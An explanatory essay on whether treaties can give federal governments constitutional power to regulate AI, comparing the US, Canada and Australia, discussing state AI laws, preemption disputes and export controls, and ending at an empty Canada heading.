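# Treaty obligations as a constitutional basis for national AI regulation in federal states

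## Why would a national government look to a treaty for power over AI?

A federation is a country whose constitution divides the power to make laws between a central government and constituent states, which some countries call provinces, cantons or Länder. Neither level can take over the other's subjects by passing an ordinary statute. A central government that wants a single national law on AI therefore needs a head of power, meaning a subject on which the constitution lets its legislature act, and it may not have one for large parts of AI policy.

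Treaties are one possible way around the difficulty. Central governments conduct foreign relations almost everywhere, and in some federations, but not others, a treaty allows the national legislature to pass laws on subjects that would otherwise belong to the constituent states. A treaty has this effect in Australia but not in Canada, even though both are former British dominions with parliamentary governments.

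### How federations divide lawmaking

Federal constitutions reserve some subjects for one level of government. On others, both levels can legislate under what lawyers call concurrent powers, and national law normally prevails if the two conflict. The power to legislate on subjects the constitution doesn't list, called the residual power, goes to one level or the other.

Federal constitutions divide powers quite differently. *Comparing Federal Systems* (Watts, 2008) describes India's constitution as having an exclusive national list of 97 entries, a state list of 66 and a concurrent list of 47. The constitutions of the United States and Australia list national powers, most of them concurrent, and leave an undefined remainder to the states. Canada's has exclusive lists for both levels of government and very few concurrent subjects, including agriculture and immigration, and it leaves the remainder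 to the federal Parliament.

A national government with a short list of powers can still be strong. Watts observes that where the states hold only the powers the constitution doesn't list, courts have tended to read the listed national powers broadly, and the states' powers have shrunk. The founders of Canada, India and Malaysia wanted a strong central government and listed what they thought were limited provincial or state powers. Courts there have tended to read those powers broadly, which has limited the central government.

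Some federations also separate making a law from administering it. In Germany, Austria and Switzerland, the states administer much of the national legislation, whereas in the United States, Canada and Australia, each level of government mostly administers its own. A German AI statute could therefore depend on state officials for enforcement even if nobody doubted the federal government's power to pass it.

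### Why AI fits no single head of power

According to Watts, federations usually give the national government power over defence, foreign relations, currency, customs and trade across borders. The constituent states usually control schools, health services, social welfare, labour relations and the maintenance of law. Countries differ on which level of government controls criminal law, civil law and the police.

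AI falls under both national and state powers. Diagnostic software in a hospital is a health matter, a tool that ranks job applicants is an employment matter, face recognition in a police force is a policing matter, and automated marking in a school is an education matter. The same underlying model may be used in all four, and the company that sells it across state borders engages in interstate trade.

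One response is to treat AI as a new subject that the constitution never assigned, so that it falls under the residual power. In Canada that would give Ottawa the whole field. Benoît Pelletier (2023), a constitutional lawyer and former Quebec minister, rejected this argument in *Policy Options*. He called AI "an aggregate of both provincial and federal matters" and pointed out that otherwise every technological advance would automatically become a federal matter. He also didn't think AI had the "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that the Supreme Court of Canada requires of a subject of national concern. In his view, Ottawa can use its powers over trade and commerce and over criminal law, and the provinces theirs over property and civil rights and over local matters.

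His argument is persuasive for the uses of AI but weaker for the development of the most capable models, because few companies build them and their risks cross provincial borders. The 2026 National AI Framework, a US federal policy document, makes roughly this distinction. According to *Constitutional Collision*, by the law firm MBHB, the framework leaves states more room to regulate the use of AI than its development, which the framework classes as an "inherently interstate phenomenon".

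Opinions differ on how much AI regulation lies beyond a central government's power. Pelletier thought that Bill C-27, the federal bill that contained Canada's proposed AI statute, was valid under the trade and criminal law powers. A witness whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca was far more doubtful, saying that Parliament had "very little jurisdiction" over a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and that a small company in Nova Scotia that adopted an AI system would usually be outside its jurisdiction too. No court had to decide between these views. According to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a compliance framework for Canadian AI rules, the bill died in January 2025, and the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not table a successor.

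Australia's constitution has no provision on AI either. Lawyers have turned to the national power over "postal, telegraphic, telephonic and other like services", which The Global Legal Post's *Australia*, a guide for practitioners, says only "may be" usable. In the United States, the gap so far has been in legislation. Rubenstein (2025), in *Federalism & Algorithms*, notes that the Congress of 2023 and 2024 considered dozens of AI bills and passed none that regulated the private market. He argues that most AI rules fall comfortably within the states' authority over health, safety and welfare, and that Congress can displace state law by passing a statute but not merely by failing to act.

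### Making a treaty, being bound by it, carrying it out

A government that turns to a treaty first negotiates and signs the text. It then ratifies the treaty, which binds the country; signature alone usually does not. Canada, for example, signed the Council of Europe's AI Convention in February 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no Canadian ratification. Finally, a legislature with the necessary power has to pass an implementing law, a domestic statute that carries out the treaty.

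People often confuse entering into a treaty with implementing it. In *Treaties and the Commonwealth Constitution*, an Australian Senate committee traced the confusion to the constitutional text. Entering into treaties is an executive power under section 61, which does not mention them. Implementing them is a legislative power under section 51(xxix), which refers only to "external affairs". An earlier draft had read "external affairs and treaties", but delegates to the 1898 convention struck out the last two words with hardly any discussion. The committee's evidence suggests that they were thinking about who could enter into treaties, since Australia was to be part of the British Empire and only Britain could conclude them. The delegates left open who would legislate if a treaty touched a subject that belonged to the states.

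Two attorneys-general soon gave different answers. In 1902 Alfred Deakin advised that the national government should seek the states' agreement before carrying out an international sanitary convention, because it might affect their laws. In 1906 Isaac Isaacs advised that the national Parliament could implement a treaty even on subjects otherwise outside its powers. He reasoned that the constitution reserved no subjects exclusively for the states, and that a law carrying out a promise to a foreign country was a law about external affairs, whatever else it dealt with.

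This disagreement mattered little in the 1890s, when treaties mostly concerned trade, shipping, alliances, the law of war and extradition. It matters more now because governments have since made treaties on human rights, the environment and working conditions, subjects on which states and provinces had been legislating for themselves.

Whether a country needs a law to implement a treaty depends on how its legal system receives treaties. In a dualist system, such as Australia's or Canada's, a ratified treaty does not change domestic law until a legislature enacts it. In a monist system, such as that of the Netherlands, it becomes part of domestic law without a further statute. Courts can apply the treaty directly if its terms are precise enough, in which case lawyers call it self-executing. Most countries' systems fall between the two.

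Even a monist federation will usually need a statute to regulate AI under a treaty. A duty to make companies test their AI systems, for example, requires an inspectorate, deadlines and penalties, which judges cannot create from the treaty's text. The federation will then face the same question as a dualist one about which legislature may pass the statute.

### No excuse abroad, and perhaps no power at home

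Under the general law of treaties, a federal state cannot justify failing to perform a treaty by citing its constitutional division of powers. The main text of that law is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which came into force in 1980. Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not "invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to do so, and internal law includes the constitution.

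Article 46 contains one narrow exception. A country can escape a treaty if it consented in manifest breach of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. This does not help a central government that had the power to sign but later finds that it lacks the power to pass the laws the treaty requires.

Canada has been in that position over school funding. In November 1999 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, found that Ontario's practice of funding Roman Catholic schools but no other religious schools violated the Covenant. The news agency JTA reported in *Canadian Jewish Groups Angry over Funding of Catholic Schools* (2000) that the federal government acknowledged its responsibilities under the Covenant but said education was a provincial matter over which it had little influence. This was a fair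 account of Canadian constitutional law, but it was no defence under Article 27.

When a treaty covers a field that a central government does not control, the government can stay out of the treaty, negotiate an exemption, or try to persuade the constituent states to act. It can also claim that the treaty itself gives it power over the field. That last option makes treaties attractive to a government that already wants to regulate AI.

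Article 27 governs relations between countries and gives no government legislative power within its own country, so it does not establish that claim. The argument has to come from the national constitution, and it can be made for or against national power. Sir Anthony Mason, a former Chief Justice of Australia whom the Senate committee quotes, held that courts should read the national power generously so that the country is "fully equipped to play its part on the international stage". On this view, a country that cannot keep its promises is a poor treaty partner.

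The contrary argument is that a government should not promise what it has no power to deliver. If ratifying a treaty gave the national legislature new powers, ministers could expand its authority by choosing which treaties to join, without amending the constitution. There is some historical evidence for this concern. According to an article in *E-International Relations*, making and implementing treaties are both highly centralised in Australia and less so in Canada, and as treaties spread into fields that had belonged to the constituent governments, Australia became more centralised while Canada kept more of its federal balance.

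### Four constitutional answers

Federations have settled the matter in four ways:

1. **The power follows the treaty.** Once the treaty binds the country, the central legislature may pass the implementing law whatever its subject.
2. **The power follows within judicial limits.** The central legislature may enter the constituent states' fields, but courts check such things as whether the law really carries out the treaty.
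3. **The power does not follow.** The treaty binds the country as a whole, while each level of government can legislate only on the subjects it already had.
4. **The power follows only with the states' consent or after their default.** The central legislature must first obtain the agreement of the constituent states, or wait until they have failed to act.

Political influence does not exactly match the legal powers these rules set out. Ottawa cannot enforce trade agreements in provincial fields, and Broschek and Goff (2018), in *Federalism and International Trade Policy*, report that the provinces have taken a more active part in trade negotiations since the 1980s, although no constitutional rule requires their approval. Article 32 of Germany's Basic Law, which Khan summarises in a paper for the Forum of Federations, requires the central government to consult a Land before concluding a treaty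 that affects its special circumstances, but the government can go ahead without the Land's consent.

### An example bill

An invented national AI bill with five clauses makes the four answers easier to compare:

- **Clause A.** Private developers of high-risk AI systems, and the private organisations that deploy them, must assess the risks and test the systems before first use. High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect a person's safety, rights or access to things like work and medical care.
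- **Clause B.** People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system.
- **Clause C.** State and provincial agencies must assess the AI systems they use and hear complaints about them.
- **Clause D.** The developers of the most capable models need a national licence.
- **Clause E.** State AI laws on these matters, including stricter ones, have no effect.

Clause A applies to hospitals and employers as well as software companies, so it reaches into fields that constituent states often control. Clause B is less demanding, but states have already begun to legislate on the same subject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Utah's 2024 statute requires people in regulated occupations to disclose their use of generative AI. The case for treating clause D as a national matter is stronger, for the same reasons that apply to building frontier models generally.

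Clause C is more awkward because one government would be telling another how to run its offices. In Canada, each government has tended to regulate its own use of AI. Etemad describes a federal directive that requires federal institutions to complete algorithmic impact assessments, and separate Ontario and Manitoba statutes on AI in the public sector. As of July 2026, Ontario had not yet issued the regulations needed for its statute's AI provisions.

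Clause E is a preemption clause, which displaces the law of the constituent states and so makes clauses A to D a maximum as well as a minimum standard. Without it, states might be free to set stricter rules. Governments are already disputing whether to allow this. In July 2025 the US Congress declined to enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and that December an executive order directed a task force to litigate over such laws and made certain federal funds subject to conditions concerning them. In Australia the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, calls it "a critical question" whether planned national standards will override state and territory frameworks or operate alongside them.

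A treaty also supports some of these clauses more directly than others. If a country has promised to protect people from harmful AI systems, a duty to test those systems is an obvious way to keep the promise. The central government would need a further argument to show that the same promise requires, or even permits, it to cancel a state law that protects people more.

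## How far do AI rules differ from state to state, and does it matter?

A national government has more reason to seek new powers over AI if state laws conflict or cost businesses a great deal. US states are passing many AI laws. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July. States had enacted 121 by the same date in 2025, and 159 by the end of that year.

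Those counts come from New York University's Center on Technology Policy and include almost anything a legislature does about AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed the center's list for 2024 in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images, seventeen had restricted AI in political advertising or required labels on it, and many of the remaining laws set up study bodies or funded research. Few of these laws affect how a company builds or sells a product. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts only laws with implications for private developers and deployers. Its *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 such laws in 14 states from 2023 to 2025.

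Chatbots are now the most active area of state AI legislation. Brennen counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots and similar products in 2026, eight in states under Republican control and six in states under Democratic control. Most require a warning that the chatbot isn't human, much as clause B of the example bill does, and some kind of response to users who talk about harming themselves. The laws differ on age checks and parental supervision. Engine, a lobby group for startups, points out in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that Georgia's law doesn't exempt chatbots embedded in other platforms.

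### Colorado, California and New York

Three laws dominate the American debate. Colorado's law regulates automated decisions about individuals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks from the most capable models, known as frontier models.

| | Colorado (SB 26-189) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers and deployers of tools that "materially influence" decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on nearly the same thresholds |
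| **Main duties** | Notify people; explain an adverse decision within 30 days; correct wrong data; offer human review | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney general, usually after a 60-day chance to fix the problem | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

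Colorado's original law was much stricter. The state passed the country's first comprehensive AI statute in 2024, with duties to manage risk, assess impacts and take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it even as he signed it, industry objected, and the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes a change from risk management to notices and explanations. The replacement dropped the duties that most resembled clause A.

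The replacement act is still broad. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers documentation on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and both must keep records for three years. But the act largely exempts health-care organisations subject to federal privacy law, and most of its duties don't apply to medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration regulates.

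The Californian and New York laws are similar enough that a developer can write one safety framework for both, although it must prepare for New York's shorter reporting deadline. Illinois may require more work, because its legislators have passed a frontier AI bill that adds yearly outside audits. None of these duties contradicts another, so a company that meets the most demanding version of each will generally comply everywhere, although doing so is expensive.

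### Canada and Australia

Canadian provinces have fewer AI rules than US states. Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy act has required a business to tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing. The business must give the reasons and main factors on request, and must let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The word "exclusively" makes this rule narrower than Colorado's. If a bank employee approves or refuses each loan after looking at a computer's score, Quebec's duty will usually not apply, but Colorado's may.

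Ontario regulates AI through employment law as well as its public-sector statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act of 2024. Since January 2026, employers with 25 or more employees have had to say in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. A business that operates in both provinces therefore faces different duties, but it can comply with both.

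Australian states have mostly regulated their own use of AI, through policies instead of statutes. New South Wales requires its agencies to complete an AI assessment framework before they use a system. In June 2024 the national, state and territory governments agreed on a common framework for assuring AI in government. An agreement like this can produce similar rules without national law overriding state law, but this one doesn't bind private companies.

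New South Wales went further on workplaces in November 2025, when its government introduced amendments to the state's Work Health and Safety Act on "digital work systems", which include algorithms and AI. The amendments make a business responsible for the health risks of letting such a system allocate work, such as those from excessive workloads or surveillance, and give union officials a right to inspect it. Most Australian jurisdictions base their workplace safety laws on a common model, so in regulating AI the state departed from rules that were already nearly uniform.

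### Washington's attempts to override state law

The federal government has been trying since 2025 to limit state AI laws, so far without a treaty or a statute. A House Republican budget bill included a ten-year moratorium, which failed in July 2025. The Senate removed it 99 to 1 after objections from both parties and from Republican governors, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, a civic explainer from Addicting Info. Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

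President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, on 11 December 2025. Besides ordering the litigation task force, it required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and it put federal broadband funding at risk. The order did not itself cancel any state law. The Constitution gives priority over state law to federal statutes, treaties, and regulations that an agency makes with authority from Congress, and a presidential instruction to federal officials is none of these.

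In a Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, the attorney general created the unit and complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". In March the White House issued the national framework, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted after the intervention of 24 April that the Commerce Department had still not published its list. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever it conflicted with a federal scheme.

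The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has opposed each step. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports its position that neither the president nor the commission has authority to preempt state law. The group is probably right about the president. An agency can sometimes preempt state law through a valid regulation, but a policy statement has less legal force, and Congress has passed no general AI statute for the commission to carry out.

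The Justice Department has supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in court against two states. It joined xAI's case against Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026, and the state agreed to delay enforcement. Colorado replaced the act before any court had ruled on it. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude images of real people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had shown no irreparable harm. He didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed.

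After a year of federal pressure, no court has ruled against a state AI law on the federal government's legal theories, but the pressure may have affected what states do. Brennen notes that 29 states had legislated by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, and that legislatures moved towards child safety and data centres, two subjects the executive order had said it would leave to the states. He is cautious about the cause because both subjects were popular anyway, and he found no clear sign that states with more broadband money at stake were holding back.

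Bills in Congress have meanwhile become less restrictive of state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Colorado's duties on deployers would survive, but California, New York and Illinois have been legislating in exactly these three areas.

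On 19 November Trahan proposed going further in the states' favour, with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. As of early December Congress had not passed the bill, and Democrats take control of the House in January. A floor also requires deciding which of two laws is stronger, which can be difficult. For example, a state law that demands faster incident reports than the federal law but defines incidents more narrowly protects people more in one respect and less in another.

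### The dormant Commerce Clause

Some opponents of state AI laws argue that the Constitution already forbids many of them. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred from it a limit on the states themselves. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies when Congress has not used that power.

Courts can strike down a state law on two main grounds. The law may discriminate against businesses from other states, which courts seldom allow, or it may treat everyone alike but burden interstate trade too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, the second kind of law is invalid only if the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

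Internet companies once had success with this argument. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on online material harmful to minors. Publishers couldn't tell which visitors were in New York, so the law in effect governed what they showed to everyone. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this reasoning has lost its factual basis because companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state. It cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites and remarked on how much the internet had changed.

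*Paxton* was a free speech case, so it supports the point only indirectly. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is more directly relevant. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and most of the farms affected were in other states. The Court held that effects outside California did not make the law invalid. But the justices were less united on the *Pike* test, and four would have let the producers try to prove an excessive burden. An AI company with good evidence of costs could still bring such a case.

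Its chances would depend on the kind of law. A company can limit a notice to job applicants in Colorado, but it can't train a separate frontier model for each state, so a rule about how to train models would affect customers everywhere. The Californian and New York laws mostly avoid this problem, because publishing a framework or reporting an incident doesn't change the product. New York's bill as it stood in 2025 was more likely to run into it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model in the state if it posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. To comply, a developer might have had to change the model for everyone.

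Courts have not yet decided how the doctrine applies to these laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists the Commerce Clause among the grounds of xAI's original complaint against Colorado. When the Justice Department joined the case, it relied on equal protection, arguing that the 2024 act would push companies to take account of race and sex. Its complaint didn't mention effects on other states, although the federal government's main objection to state AI laws is the burden of a patchwork of rules.

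### What the patchwork costs

There are few good figures on what it costs to comply with state AI laws. Colorado's act doesn't apply until January 2027, so nobody can have measured the cost of full compliance. California's frontier law has applied for less than a year, and only to a small number of very large companies. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of the costs and asked the state to produce one (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

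Estimates for privacy law suggest how such numbers are produced. In 2019 the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research estimated for California's attorney general that businesses would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's new privacy act. It assumed a cost per firm, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest, and multiplied by the number of firms it expected the act to cover. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, estimated that separate state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. Both figures are projections rather than measurements of what companies spent, and neither concerns AI rules.

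People debating preemption also tend to confuse the cost of a rule with the cost of having several versions of it. Crenshaw objects, for instance, that Colorado's draft would make deployers name every source of personal data, including individual brokers and employers. That may well be burdensome, but it would be burdensome in a federal law too. A single national law saves only the extra expense of tracking and meeting different versions. Small companies probably feel that expense most, because legal advice on fourteen chatbot laws costs a startup about as much as it costs Google. The thresholds in the frontier laws exempt most small companies.

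### Experiment, and the strictest state

These costs have to be weighed against the chance to learn from mistakes on a small scale. Colorado is the best example so far. Its 2024 act came out of a multistate working group and could have become a national model. Instead, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas cut its own down to a much lighter law, and Colorado eventually rewrote the original. Had Congress enacted the 2024 version nationally, every state would have had to wait for Congress to correct it. Supporters of the old act can reply that lobbying and a lawsuit stopped it before it took effect, so nobody learned whether impact assessments reduce discrimination. I would give that reply weight only on the assessments, since the act didn't have to take effect to show that other states wouldn't copy it.

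Differences between states also shrink when companies adopt the strictest large state's rule everywhere. Fu and Phillips-Robins give the example of cars. California set the first American limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s, and manufacturers treated it as a special case until New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. The industry then asked for national standards. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California seek a waiver, and manufacturers adapted to two standards.

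A frontier developer has an even stronger reason to standardise, since it sells much the same model everywhere. Once it has written a safety framework that satisfies California, it gains nothing by writing a weaker one for Ohio. Using a single framework keeps down the cost of differing state rules, but it also lets Californian legislators influence products used by people who can't vote for them. Vermont provoked Congress by exerting this kind of influence through a 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that replaced it with a far weaker standard.

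Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from such cases that Congress has good reason to override a single state's rule when it is unusual, badly designed and likely to become the national standard in practice. In September 2025 they thought no state AI law met all three conditions. California's frontier law has since come closest to meeting the third, but New York's version resembles it, so it is hardly unusual. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for national rules is strongest in model development, where there is one national market and the federal government has expertise that states lack. That supports clause D of the example bill, and perhaps a national version of the frontier laws. It supports clause E much less, because that clause would also cancel stricter state rules on how hospitals and employers use AI.

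## What can national governments regulate without a treaty?

A central government needs a treaty only for the parts of an AI law that its ordinary heads of power don't cover. Those parts differ a good deal between countries. The US Congress could enact most of the example bill now, while the Canadian Parliament would have trouble enacting much of clause A. Clause E, on cancelling state law, raises separate problems, so this section covers only clauses A to D.

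### United States: the commerce power

Most national regulation in the United States rests on Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. Starting in 1937, the Supreme Court read this power very broadly. In 1942 it let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew for his own use, because many such farmers together affected the national market.

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court set an outer limit on Congress's power over interstate commerce. It struck down a federal statute banning guns near schools, under which a student had been charged for taking a handgun to school. The Court held that Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the people, things and equipment involved in it, and activities that substantially affect it. Having a gun near a school was not an economic activity, and the statute didn't require prosecutors to prove any connection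 with interstate trade. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court used the same reasoning to strike down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence, even though Congress had made detailed findings about the effects of such violence. It said that if those effects were enough, Congress could also regulate marriage and child-rearing.

These limits matter much less once Congress regulates a market. *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) concerned two Californians who used home-grown marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed. Federal agents had destroyed six plants belonging to one of them. The Court upheld the federal ban because Congress could rationally believe that exempting home-grown marijuana would undermine its control of the national market, and the government didn't have to prove that it would.

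Companies sell AI systems across state lines and run them over the internet, so clauses A, B and D are well within the commerce power. A developer that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house has sold nothing, but under *Raich* Congress could treat the training as part of the wider market. A volunteer food bank that builds its own software to decide whom to help is a harder case. Congress could make clause A safer by limiting it to systems with a stated connection to interstate commerce. The statutes in *Lopez* and *Morrison* had no such limit.

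The law firm MBHB argues more broadly that using an AI model consumes bandwidth and electricity, both of which have interstate markets. That reasoning would let Congress regulate nearly everything people do at home, since nearly all of it consumes electricity. Congress doesn't need this argument, because AI itself is a large interstate business. The constitutional right to free speech could still restrict clauses B and D, but it limits government generally and has little to do with the division of powers.

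Clause C is less certain because it regulates state agencies. The closest precedent is *Reno v. Condon* (2000). States had been selling personal information from driver and vehicle records, and Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year from it. Congress restricted the practice and South Carolina sued. The Court unanimously upheld the statute because the information was an article of commerce and Congress was regulating the states as owners of databases, without requiring them to regulate anyone else. Complying would take up state employees' time, but the Court didn't think that made the statute invalid.

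A police force that buys face recognition software from a national supplier is also taking part in an interstate market. *Condon* gives less support for regulating a force that builds its own software and uses it only on local crimes. The Court there declined to decide whether gathering and keeping data within a state would be enough to justify federal regulation. *Morrison* also treated the suppression of violent crime as the best example of a power that belongs to the states.

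Congress might rely on the Fourteenth Amendment for part of clause C, since the amendment lets it enforce equal protection and due process against state governments. It would need evidence that state agencies were using AI in ways that violated those rights. A general duty to assess every system would be difficult to justify on that basis alone. Congress can probably enact most of clause C under the commerce power if it regulates the agencies' own systems. It can't make the agencies police private companies, because a separate rule bars it from commanding state governments.

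### Licensing through export controls

The US government has already restricted the release of frontier models without a licensing statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

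The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let it send a company an "is informed" letter imposing a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that they cover the department's order. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the order applied to all foreign nationals. The rules on foreigners within the United States also apply only when technology is "released" to them, and a person who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers produced by its training.

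The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a rival, a process called distillation. But the essay points out that the same rules exclude ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

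The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. A week later, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department had ended the restrictions after a review. By then, the restrictions had probably affected other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It waited for official approval before a general release in July.

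The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing that Congress never explicitly authorised. The think tank's Adam Conner made the same charge in the title of an October article on the legal site Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) added that the administration still hadn't published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The 2 June executive order behind the framework expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Just Security observed that the president could not lawfully have imposed it without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress.

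Export controls are therefore a weak substitute for clause D, though not for constitutional reasons. Congress already has power over foreign and interstate commerce, so it could pass a licensing statute without a treaty whenever it had the votes. Until it does, agencies must satisfy the major questions doctrine, which, as MBHB explains, requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

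### Paying states to comply

Congress can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. Under *South Dakota v. Dole*, a 1987 case about the drinking age, it must state the conditions clearly and relate them to the purpose of the funds. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding unless they expanded the programme, because the threat left them no real choice.

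The administration's attempt to use broadband money against state AI laws runs into these rules. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, puts the amount at about $21 billion and objects that the broadband statute never mentions AI. A commentator in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* questioned whether the condition was related closely enough to broadband and whether it coerced the states. According to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), about $20 billion remained unspent at the end of June, and the agency in charge was promising new guidance that summer.

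Congress could avoid most of these objections with a new grant. For example, it could pay states to modernise their computer systems and require them to assess any AI they bought with the money. That would achieve much of clause C without a direct command, though only in states that accepted the grant.

### Australia: companies and communications

The Australian Parliament has power over foreign corporations and over Australian "trading or financial corporations". In the *Work Choices* case of 2006, the states and several unions challenged a national employment law that rested mainly on this power. The High Court upheld the law by five votes to two. The majority held that Parliament could regulate a corporation's activities and relationships, including those with its employees, and not just its trading.

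Parliament can therefore impose most of clause A on software companies, banks and private hospitals, so long as they are incorporated. In a 2024 proposals paper, the national government suggested similar duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI, as the Global Legal Post guide describes. Clause D is even easier to impose, because sole traders and partnerships are unlikely to build a frontier model.

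The corporations power doesn't cover a medical practice run as a partnership, a self-employed recruiter, an unincorporated charity, a police force or an ordinary state department. It does cover some public bodies, because courts look at whether a body carries on substantial trading. In 2015 the High Court held that Queensland Rail was a trading corporation, although a state statute declared that it was not a body corporate.

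Parliament's communications power, in section 51(v), fills part of the gap. The High Court decided in 1935 that radio was a service "like" the telegraph and telephone, and the same reasoning should extend to the internet. Clause B therefore probably applies to a sole trader's online chatbot. National regulation of online services has begun to include AI. The Global Legal Post describes a 2023 draft standard under the Online Safety Act that sets monitoring and notification duties for services whose generative models could produce seriously harmful material. But software that a doctor runs on a surgery computer isn't a communications service merely because the doctor downloaded it.

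Neither power supports clause C for most state agencies. A separate constitutional rule stops Parliament from seriously impairing a state's ability to function as a government, but a duty to assess software probably wouldn't do that. The main difficulty is that Parliament lacks a head of power, a gap a treaty might fill.

The states can also fill the gap themselves, because the constitution lets them refer subjects to the national Parliament. After *Work Choices*, the national employment law still didn't apply to many small employers that weren't companies. By the start of 2010, every state except Western Australia had referred power over most of these employers.

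### Canada: three partial powers

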